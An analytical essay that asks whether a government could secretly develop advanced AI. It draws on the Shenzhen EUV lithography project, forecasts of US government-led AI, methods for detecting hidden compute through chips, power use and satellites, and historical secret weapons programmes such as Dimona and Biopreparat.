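### The secret lithography project in Shenzhen

In one well-reported recent case, the Chinese state ran a large technology project in secret, though its product is a machine for making chips. Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML had previously mastered the technology, and former ASML engineers reverse-engineered it. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Huawei helped coordinate thousands of engineers at companies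 and state institutes across the country, and kept its own teams from knowing about one another's work.

The team finished the prototype in early 2025, and Reuters published its report that December. By then, the government's wider push for chip self-sufficiency had lasted six years. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive still said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about useful machines, because the prototype generated the right kind of light but had produced no working chips. People close to the project considered 2030 a more realistic date for working chips than the government's target of 2028.

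Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Others confirmed parts of the story, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays the investigation and adds no independent confirmation. Some public evidence is consistent with the story. A team under ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and in March 2025 an optics institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Outsiders could have seen this evidence, and they already knew that China wanted to make its own advanced chips, but they did not know that a machine existed until insiders talked.

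The case makes it more plausible that a government would try to hide a major AI project, and it shows that such projects can leak. It can't show how often they leak, because a project that never leaked would not be in the news.

### A forecast of government-led AI

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, published in 2025, reports numerical forecasts for the American case. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The experts' backgrounds included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and AI companies' public-sector divisions. The organisers used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which participants make individual forecasts, discuss each other's reasons, and then forecast again. The organisers average the final forecasts and don't require a consensus.

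Participants had to imagine that the first AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold appears in the United States by the end of 2035. They then gave the probability that the government had led the project. To count as leading it, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and also had to acquire the finished model. The average answer was 34%, or 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the experts. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% among five types of project:

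| Type of project | Who builds the system | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Two or more laboratories under government coordination | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A company begins and a government laboratory finishes | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | One company, on government orders | 3% |

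Four participants favoured a consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. A government laboratory, the option closest to the popular idea of a secret programme, got only 4%, and four participants pointed out that such laboratories were far behind in computing power and especially in talent. If the government did lead, participants gave an average 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project. Multiplying this by the average chance they gave of the government leading yields about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control.

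Historical data gave higher figures. The organisers had collected 35 past American innovations in five reference classes, or sets of comparable cases. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, but only 23% of the notable AI developments. Weighting the five classes equally produced an estimate of 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing this data, most of them only slightly. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were more sceptical than the workshop participants, and put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at 13%.

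The 34% is not the probability of a secret programme, because it would include a publicly announced consortium and exclude a secret programme that came second or never reached a tenfold speed-up. The forecast also includes projects that might not begin for years. Four participants thought that the government would probably be too slow if the system arrived within the next several years. That objection is stronger now than in 2025, because METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic.

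### Buying AI or controlling how it is built

Three participants thought the government was more likely to wait for somebody else to build a system and then acquire it. This substitution argument is a serious reason to doubt that a state programme exists, because a government that can use companies' models has less need to build its own, and private investors pay for most of the research. American policy fits the argument. The June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register (2026) commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" on AI innovation and security, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt what companies make. The PLA's tenders suggest a similar preference in China.

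The lithography case also supports the argument. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the Chinese state had to build its own. By contrast, a Chinese army unit that wants a capable language model can put out a tender for one.

But buying is a poor substitute when a government does not trust the seller. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially alter it without approval. Officials might decide that a contract does not give them enough protection. They might also fear theft. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. A model that a company also sells to everyone else gives an army little advantage over rivals who can buy or steal it. The workshop's participants raised similar concerns, including that companies might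 not develop military capabilities quickly enough.

These worries are more serious for recursive self-improvement than for ordinary military software. Whoever controls the research gets each new model first and decides whether to build the next one, while a customer has to wait until the company has finished with a model and decides to sell it. If AI could make research ten times as fast, a six-month wait would put a government behind by what used to be five years of progress. A government that believed this could reasonably want some control over the research as well as access to the models.

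A government still might not want its own laboratory. It could keep a copy of a company's model in a secure facility, pay for a separate training run, or take over the company's most important decisions. Consortia and private contractors account for 23 of the workshop's 34 percentage points, and even the secret project in Shenzhen depends on Huawei. If either government has a hidden programme, it therefore probably relies on the engineers and data centres of well-known companies. The strongest sign would be officials deciding when a company starts or stops training a model. The American framework's review of finished models before release gives officials much less control than that.

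## What would a hidden programme need?

A secret programme inside a well-known AI company would need very little beyond the chips, staff and data centres that the company already has for its public work. Only their use would be secret. The same is true of a government that works through such a company. A government laboratory working alone, or a group that nobody considers a leading developer, would have to gather chips, electricity, buildings, researchers, algorithms and money without outsiders working out why. Some of these are easy to trace in large quantities, while others leave almost no trace in any quantity, so the chance of detection depends heavily on how much of each the programme needs.

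### Chips, electricity and buildings

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible at present because it would have to be so large and complex. A hidden programme would therefore have to use chips from a known factory, and somebody has a record of making and selling them.

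Chips are harder to trace after they are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total. That figure is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of how many chips a secret programme has, because most untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into.

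Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or how it is being used. Epoch had traced just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

Electricity use rises with the number of chips. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical American households. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). Newer chips need less power for the same work.

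All of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is what makes a data centre recognisable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of different sizes:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive from outside |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
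| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | The same on a much larger scale, and difficult to conceal even deliberately |

Satellite images reliably show data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. This threshold comes from a single open study, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the threshold is for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

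Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which its authors thought was probably too low. The size of a data centre is therefore much more useful for detecting a programme whose existence is secret than one where only the purpose is secret.

### Researchers, algorithms and money

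The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by a MIRI researcher, examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, and estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant expertise. The estimate draws on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives a range from thousands, if only technical staff at frontier companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does.

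Recruiting many people from a small pool is easy to notice. If there were 30,000 such people, a programme that employed 300 of them would have taken 1% of the field, and many of the rest would know someone who had left. A programme that employed ten might go unnoticed, and one that relied on AI workers would need fewer people.

Algorithms are the least visible input. A better training method may be a few lines of code or an idea that can be explained in a conversation. It needs no supplier or building, and outsiders can learn of it only if somebody publishes it, leaks it or uses it in a model that others can examine. A hidden programme can also start from published research and models that anyone can download.

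The cost depends mostly on the number of chips. If one H100-equivalent costs $30,000 (an assumed round number), eight cost $240,000, 20,000 cost $600 million, and 500,000 cost $15 billion, before any spending on buildings, power or staff. A university department could buy eight with a research grant, but only governments and very rich companies could buy 500,000, and many accountants and suppliers would see part of that spending.

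### Small experiments and frontier training

The visibility of AI research therefore depends on how much computing power it takes. Scher reports that his colleague Peter Barnett analysed the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. The developers of about half of these innovations had used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The corresponding figure for total calculations was around 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which eight H100s running at their theoretical top speed could complete in about a day and a half.

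Eight chips fit in a single server. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. There are millions of AI chips, and thousands of laboratories have good reasons to own a few. An inspector who found the server would still have to work out whether its owner was using it for forbidden research, a doctoral project or routine business work.

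Parshall is more optimistic about finding small clusters. In his analysis of the American grid, even a site with 16 chips uses too much power to pass for a home. If it had its own electricity meter, it would also stand out among businesses, because most use much less power at night and AI chips run around the clock. In a sample of 796 large buildings, only 0.8% had such a steady load. Utilities already find hidden loads this size or smaller. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16-chip site would draw. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites roughly the size of Parshall's, and the utility cut the theft by more than 80%.

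These cases show that a search for small loads can find many of them. But the Canadian utility was looking for stolen electricity, which shows up as a gap between the power it supplied and the power it billed. Parshall's smallest site also has twice as many chips as the cluster Scher describes, and his method assumes that a government has organised a national search and will send inspectors to suspicious addresses. No government has announced such a search for AI chips. Scher's conclusion holds for now, though this may be due as much to a lack of searching as to any physical limit on detection.

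Parshall calculates that training a frontier model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a million times as many as in the small experiments, would occupy roughly 20,000 H100s for two years. They would draw about 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes, and would need at least 5,000 square metres for the chips and their cooling. Such a site is well above the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

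Many experiments fall between these extremes. Scher cites practitioners who say that ideas that work in small tests often fail in large models, so researchers must test them at a larger scale before trusting them. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much computing power goes into training. A secret laboratory could invent such a method on one server without being able to tell that it was important.

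A few researchers with one server could look for better algorithms without anyone knowing. To achieve recursive self-improvement, they would also need chips to run AI systems that do the research, to run larger tests and to train the next model. They could use fewer chips by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Still, the programmes that are hardest to detect are mostly those that have made little progress.

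### An estimate for a hidden Chinese project

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a state could hide is in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group also considered whether China could cheat. It estimated, with 80% confidence, that a hidden Chinese project could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the agreement began.

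The estimate assumes that both countries have agreed to move their AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. It also assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. It covers only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that inspectors would account for about 98.5% of chips by finding most of them in giant data centres and tracing others through manufacturers' customer records.

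In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. China could plausibly obtain that many outside official channels, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025. The forecasters' median for the hidden project was 1.5 million before they allowed for the chance of detection. They think inspectors would very probably find a project with 500,000, but are less sure of this than of their other conclusions.

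The forecasters expect the project to be slow even if nobody finds it, because they regard computing power as a key driver of progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that they calculated a project with about 1.5% of the computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report, in a summary of a podcast about the scenario, that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

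Part of that slowness comes from the agreement. Because algorithms spread more easily than chips, the two governments in the scenario restrict algorithmic progress and let the open projects improve mainly by adding chips. The hidden project therefore has few new ideas to copy. A hidden project today could copy much more, because companies and universities still publish methods and release models.

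The estimate doesn't suggest that China is running such a project, and it doesn't limit what a government could use in secret now. Without an agreement, a government doesn't need to keep chips from inspectors. It can own a large data centre openly and hide only what it does there. The world also has fewer chips than in the scenario. A quarter of one per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted would be about 50,000 chips, which is still several times the number at which satellites can recognise a data centre. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give only a 5% to 20% chance that anything like it will happen, so the conditions behind the estimate will probably never hold in full.

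The most important objection in the comments on the scenario's announcement was that somebody might discover a much more efficient way for machines to learn, and then need little hardware to build a superhuman system. Another commenter thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but agreed that it was an important crux. A third pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could probably run hidden projects with more chips and knowledge than any outsider. If both learned of a very efficient algorithm, each could use it without the other knowing.

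Other objections suggest the forecasters worried too much about hidden projects. One commenter believed most AI chips fail after about five years, which would be a serious problem for a project that needed more than a decade and could not buy replacements. The commenter also put the chance that spies would discover a hidden project at over 70%. That figure was for a world where the great powers had destroyed their chip factories and were watching each other closely, so it would be too high for a world with no such agreement. The forecasters had different intuitions about hidden projects while they were writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

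### How much slower would it be?

The hidden project's handicap is clearer when it is compared with a single leading company rather than the whole world. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development. If a leading company has a fifth of that half, or 20 million, the hidden project's 500,000 would be one-fortieth of the company's research computing.

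Doubling the number of chips rarely doubles the speed of research, because some experiments duplicate others and some have to wait for earlier results. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, so that four times as many chips make research twice as fast, the project would need a little over six years to make the progress that the company makes in one. If speed were proportional to computing power, it would need 40 years. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the forecasters' range.

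| Hidden share of world computing | H100-equivalents | Share of the company's research computing | Time to match one company year (proportional) | Time to match one company year (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 1% | 100 years | 10 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 2.5% | 40 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 14% | 7 years | 2.7 years |

If computing power didn't limit research at all, the answer would be one year in every row, provided that the hidden project had equally good researchers. The comparison therefore depends on how much computing power limits frontier research, which Scher writes is not publicly known. He adds that earlier studies disagree about how serious a bottleneck computing power would be for automated research, citing 2025 work by Whitfill and Wu and by Tom Davidson.

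The case for a severe bottleneck is that AI research is experimental. Researchers can't tell whether a training method works in a large model without testing it. A company that suddenly had ten times as many researchers and no more chips would soon have a long queue of untested ideas. Barnett's finding about small experiments is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because he started from innovations already used in two successful models. Researchers presumably had many other ideas that looked just as good on eight chips and then failed at scale.

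The opposing case is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more informative tests, stop failing ones early and learn more from each result. If AI systems became much better at this than people, they might make rapid progress with the chips they had. Half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis came from very small experiments. One reader of *AI 2040* also assumed that a human brain performs about a quadrillion operations per second, roughly what a single H100 can do. On that assumption, 500,000 chips have the raw processing power of half a million brains, and the project lacks only an algorithm that uses them as well as a brain would. But estimates of the brain's processing power are very rough, and the comparison doesn't show how hard such an algorithm would be to find.

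The dispute is mainly about whether extra thought can replace experiments. Even if it can, a hidden project with few chips would be at a disadvantage, because AI researchers also run on chips. At equal efficiency, one-fortieth of the chips can run only one-fortieth as many AI researchers. A small group of human geniuses could once hope to outthink a large company, but the hidden project's AI researchers would be far outnumbered by systems at least as good as they are. The project might overcome this by making a discovery that the company had missed. Without one, it would probably fall further behind each year.

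A state programme could be six or forty times slower than the leading companies and still count as a state programme. An unknown group has to match the known developers, which would be much harder with few enough chips to escape notice.

### Ways to find a hidden project

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at secret projects. They include protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and officials, international search warrants, sting operations and ordinary intelligence work. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher offers the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme as a model for rewarding informants.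 It pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The physical methods need different amounts of cooperation. A government can photograph another country's data centres from space without asking, but it needs permission to fly over them and help from local utilities to read their electricity meters. American grid data could help the US government find an unknown group in Texas. The same data would be little help to a journalist looking for a programme run by the US government, which could restrict access to it.

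Electricity use can also help show what a known site is used for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm that training produces in a data centre's power use. In simulations where the operator declared training runs to be ordinary use of a finished model but did nothing else to hide them, the method detected at least 96% of those runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Using it requires someone to know about the building and be able to install a meter that takes at least two readings per second.

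Most of these proposals are for a future agreement, and governments may not be using them today. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's consent. If agencies already have such methods, they have good reason to keep the methods and findings secret.

Scher suggests that agencies could look for hidden AI projects much as they once looked for secret weapons programmes, by recruiting sources and intercepting communications. He expects AI research to be harder to find, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

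## How long did past secret weapons programmes stay hidden?

Past secret programmes stayed hidden from the public for between about two years and nearly three decades. Foreign intelligence services usually found out sooner, though often they learned only that something existed. The table covers seven weapons programmes and one purely mathematical secret, the invention of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. "Confirmation" means a foreign service or international inspectors had firm evidence.

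| Programme | Start | First foreign suspicion | Confirmation | Public knowledge | Time hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (American atomic bomb) | 1942 | By 1942 | 1943 | August 1945 | 3 years |
| Dimona (Israeli reactor) | October 1957 | July 1960 | December 1960 | December 1960 | 3 years |
| South African atomic bombs | 1974 | 1977 | 1993 | March 1993 | 19 years |
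| Biopreparat (Soviet biological weapons) | Mid-1970s | By 1979 | Late 1989 | 1992 | About 17 years |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1981–82 | By 1990 | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | About 10 years |
| Natanz (Iranian enrichment plant) | About 2000 | Undisclosed | February 2003 | August 2002 | About 2 years |
| Al Kibar (Syrian reactor) | About 2001 | By 2006 | 2007 | April 2008 | About 7 years |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | January 1970 | None known | None known | December 1997 | Almost 28 years |

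These figures depend on what counts as the secret. The public learned of Israel's reactor after three years, but had no strong evidence of the weapons made with it until 1986. Iran kept its plant at Natanz secret for about two years, and the research behind it for 17.

### The Manhattan Project and Dimona

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A few congressional leaders learned of it in 1944, but most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing what the money was for. Meanwhile, people inside the project gave its general outlines and many sensitive technical details to the Soviet Union, as the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* recounts. Investigators did not identify the best known of these spies, the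 physicist Klaus Fuchs, until 1950.

One Soviet physicist noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in physics journals, and other attentive readers might have noticed too. But nothing public showed how far the Manhattan Project had got until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. For about two years, a foreign government knew more about the project than most members of Congress did.

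Israel hid its nuclear project mainly from the United States, a friendly country that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and could have pressured Israel's suppliers. In October 1957 Israel signed a secret agreement with France for a large plutonium-producing reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and construction began in early 1958. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how American officials overlooked the reactor for more than two years.

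In April 1958 an American diplomat asked the head of Israel's atomic energy commission about press reports of nuclear cooperation with France. The Israeli official played down the reports but mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor. American analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that the United States was supplying. The State Department then filed the record of the conversation under general research instead of nuclear energy, so nuclear analysts were less likely to find it.

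In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American official that Norway had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, which this type of reactor needs. The memo recording this got lost among middle-ranking staff, and senior officials didn't see it until December 1960. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* describes another missed clue, a mid-1959 intelligence report about the site. Analysts discounted the report because another claim in it was demonstrably untrue.

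Business gossip finally alerted the Americans. In late July 1960 an employee of the company supplying the small reactor told American diplomats he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. Washington asked its embassies to find out more, but gave the request only routine priority. That September the American ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter, and someone on board asked what it was. Their Israeli host, caught by surprise, said it was a textile plant.

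In November 1960 Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, returned from a visit to Israel convinced that it had a large classified project. He had noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared programmes needed, and somebody had let slip that one institute expected to work with grams of plutonium. Military attachés had also photographed the site, where the reactor's dome was plainly visible. On 8 December an American intelligence estimate concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the site. Newspapers reported the story within two weeks.

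A careful reader of the press could have suspected a French-Israeli nuclear project as early as 1958, because the *Jerusalem Post* had reported on the two countries' atomic cooperation. But that reader could not have learned where the reactor was or how large it would be. People living nearby had a better chance of finding out. The Nuclear Museum cites a claim that as many as 2,500 French people were secretly living at Dimona by the end of the 1950s.

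Finding the reactor did not show whether Israel would use it to make weapons. For that, Israel also needed a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, and it hid one in a six-storey underground building. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found one American report from December 1960 which stated that Dimona would include such a plant. Until the late 1960s, every later American assessment that they know of left open whether Dimona would have one.

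Other countries' agencies did worse. In 1985 West Germany's foreign intelligence service told a minister that it had still found no proof of operational Israeli nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. A year later Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs and a detailed account to a British newspaper.

### South Africa, Iraq, Iran and Syria

South Africa's programme came under suspicion in August 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States and the press reported it, so the public had grounds to suspect a South African bomb. But they could not know whether the country had built one until March 1993, when President de Klerk announced that it had built six and dismantled them all.

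The bomb programme had reportedly employed about 1,000 people, never more than 300 at once, although thousands more probably worked in uranium mining and enrichment, which were not secret. To check the announcement, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output from its original records. The result matched the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, or about 5%. The agency considers 25 kilograms enough for a first bomb. So even though the government opened its records and let the inspectors interview its staff, they could verify the stock only to within about one bomb's worth of material.

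Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. By 1990 Western governments knew that it was buying bomb components, and a newspaper reader could have known this too, because British customs had publicly seized some at Heathrow. But the same governments missed Iraq's main enrichment effort, which used giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned soon after the Second World War. IAEA inspectors who regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s had missed it as well. An Iraqi defector and a new team of inspectors with much greater powers exposed it in the months after the 1991 Gulf War. (In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments made the opposite mistake, and accused Iraq of having weapons programmes that no longer existed.)

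An exile group publicly revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in August 2002. Once people knew where to look, commercial satellite images showed the construction, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. They found particles of highly enriched uranium in dust from surfaces inside. Iran later admitted that it had been working on centrifuges, the machines installed at Natanz, since 1985. The research had gone on in small workshops and laboratories for about 15 years before Iran started to build a plant that a satellite could see.

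American analysts had noticed a large building in Syria's eastern desert by 2006, but they could not tell from satellite images what it was for, because Syria had disguised the shape of the reactor inside. Israel had reportedly started re-examining old intelligence about the region after failing to notice that Libya was buying nuclear equipment. In 2007 it obtained photographs taken inside the Syrian building, and its aircraft destroyed the building that September. The United States published the evidence in April 2008. Before then, a member of the public with good satellite images would have seen only a plain, box-shaped building.

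### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1972 the Soviet Union endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. Over the next twenty years it secretly built the largest biological warfare establishment in the world. Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the programme stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Biopreparat was a huge research organisation that the Soviet Union set up in the mid-1970s with a civilian cover story. This was a good cover because legitimate vaccine research also needs microbiologists, fermenters and dangerous germs.

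The first strong sign of the programme was an accident in the spring of 1979. Workers at a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over part of the city. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the Soviet figures were 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Nobody knows the true number, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

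The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The first public report of the outbreak appeared in October 1979 in a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. American agencies concluded that people had inhaled spores from the military site, and the two governments argued about it throughout the 1980s. In April 1988 Soviet officials presented a detailed version of the meat story in the United States. Some Western scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had studied the case for years.

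The argument lasted so long because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people sometimes catch it from them. An outbreak in a Soviet city was therefore only weak evidence of a weapons laboratory. Settling the question required better evidence, of a kind that a leak would produce and bad meat would not. Meselson found it himself after the Soviet Union had collapsed and he could work in the city.

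*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) plotted where the victims had lived and worked, using public health records and two years of interviews with survivors. Most had been in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line, which ran parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims were concentrated downwind of the facility.

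The accident had exposed only one laboratory. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain and began to reveal the scale of the programme. The American and British governments protested, but documents in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders rebuffed them and debated how to maintain the cover-up. The public got no admission until 1992, when President Yeltsin said that the military had caused the outbreak. Outsiders reading the press could have suspected the Sverdlovsk laboratory from late 1979, but they had almost no way to learn about Biopreparat.

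### The invention of public-key cryptography

GCHQ's secret needed no factory, and for most of the time GCHQ kept it, nobody outside the intelligence world suspected it. In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to get a secret key to the recipient, usually by courier. Armed forces and banks moved large quantities of keys, and cryptographers assumed that this was unavoidable. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis describes realising in bed one night that it might not be. If the recipient took part in the encryption, the two sides would not need to share a secret beforehand. He proved in a few minutes that this was possible in theory, and wrote it up in a classified report in January 1970.

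He could not find a practical method, but two younger colleagues did. Clifford Cocks described one in November 1973 and Malcolm Williamson another in January 1974. Each found his in less than an hour, according to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. In Cocks's method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and openly sends their product, *N*. The sender turns a message *M* into the coded number *C*, the remainder when *M*<sup>*N*</sup> is divided by *N*.

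As a small example, suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so *N* is 35, and the message is the number 2. The sender divides 2<sup>35</sup> by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the two primes to work out two exponents, 5 and 3. Dividing 18<sup>5</sup> by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18<sup>3</sup> by 5. The message must be 2, because that is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and when divided by 5. An eavesdropper who could split 35 into 5 and 7 could do the same, but splitting the product of two very large primes is extremely hard.

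American academics soon had the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published theirs in 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA method, of which Cocks's is a special case. GCHQ said nothing while they became famous. It planned to reveal its own work in 1987, but changed its mind after a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. Cocks announced the discovery in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

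A few hints had reached Diffie in the early 1980s. The head of America's National Security Agency had claimed that his agency already knew of the method, and when Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him, "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. But outsiders had no building, purchase or other evidence to check these remarks against. Even after the announcement, GCHQ would not release the original papers. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports a historian's complaint that nobody could be sure the versions GCHQ put online were unaltered. Experts accepted GCHQ's claim mostly because they found it credible.

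### What gave the programmes away

People gave away more of these secrets than satellites or accounts did. Spies told Moscow about the American bomb, a conversation with an oil executive led to the discovery of Dimona, and defectors exposed Biopreparat and much of Iraq's enrichment programme. Insiders also revealed China's secret lithography project in Shenzhen. The National Academies' report argues that human sources are especially valuable for finding secret production, because even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people to make nuclear weapons, any one of whom could reveal the work. A hidden AI programme might need far fewer people.

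Images mattered most when somebody already knew where to look. The main exception is the Kalahari test site, though even that image could not show whether South Africa had a bomb. Budgets revealed almost nothing. American officials began to ask how Israel had paid for Dimona only after they discovered it, and within two weeks they produced estimates ranging from $40 million to $200 million.

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what later became known, and summarised his results for Good Authority. Agencies were typically less accurate about programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though international supply chains should be easier to trace than domestic ones. They also made more mistakes about large, complex programmes and about countries that produced nuclear energy. A large civilian industry gives a secret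 project cover, and the civilian AI industry is very large.

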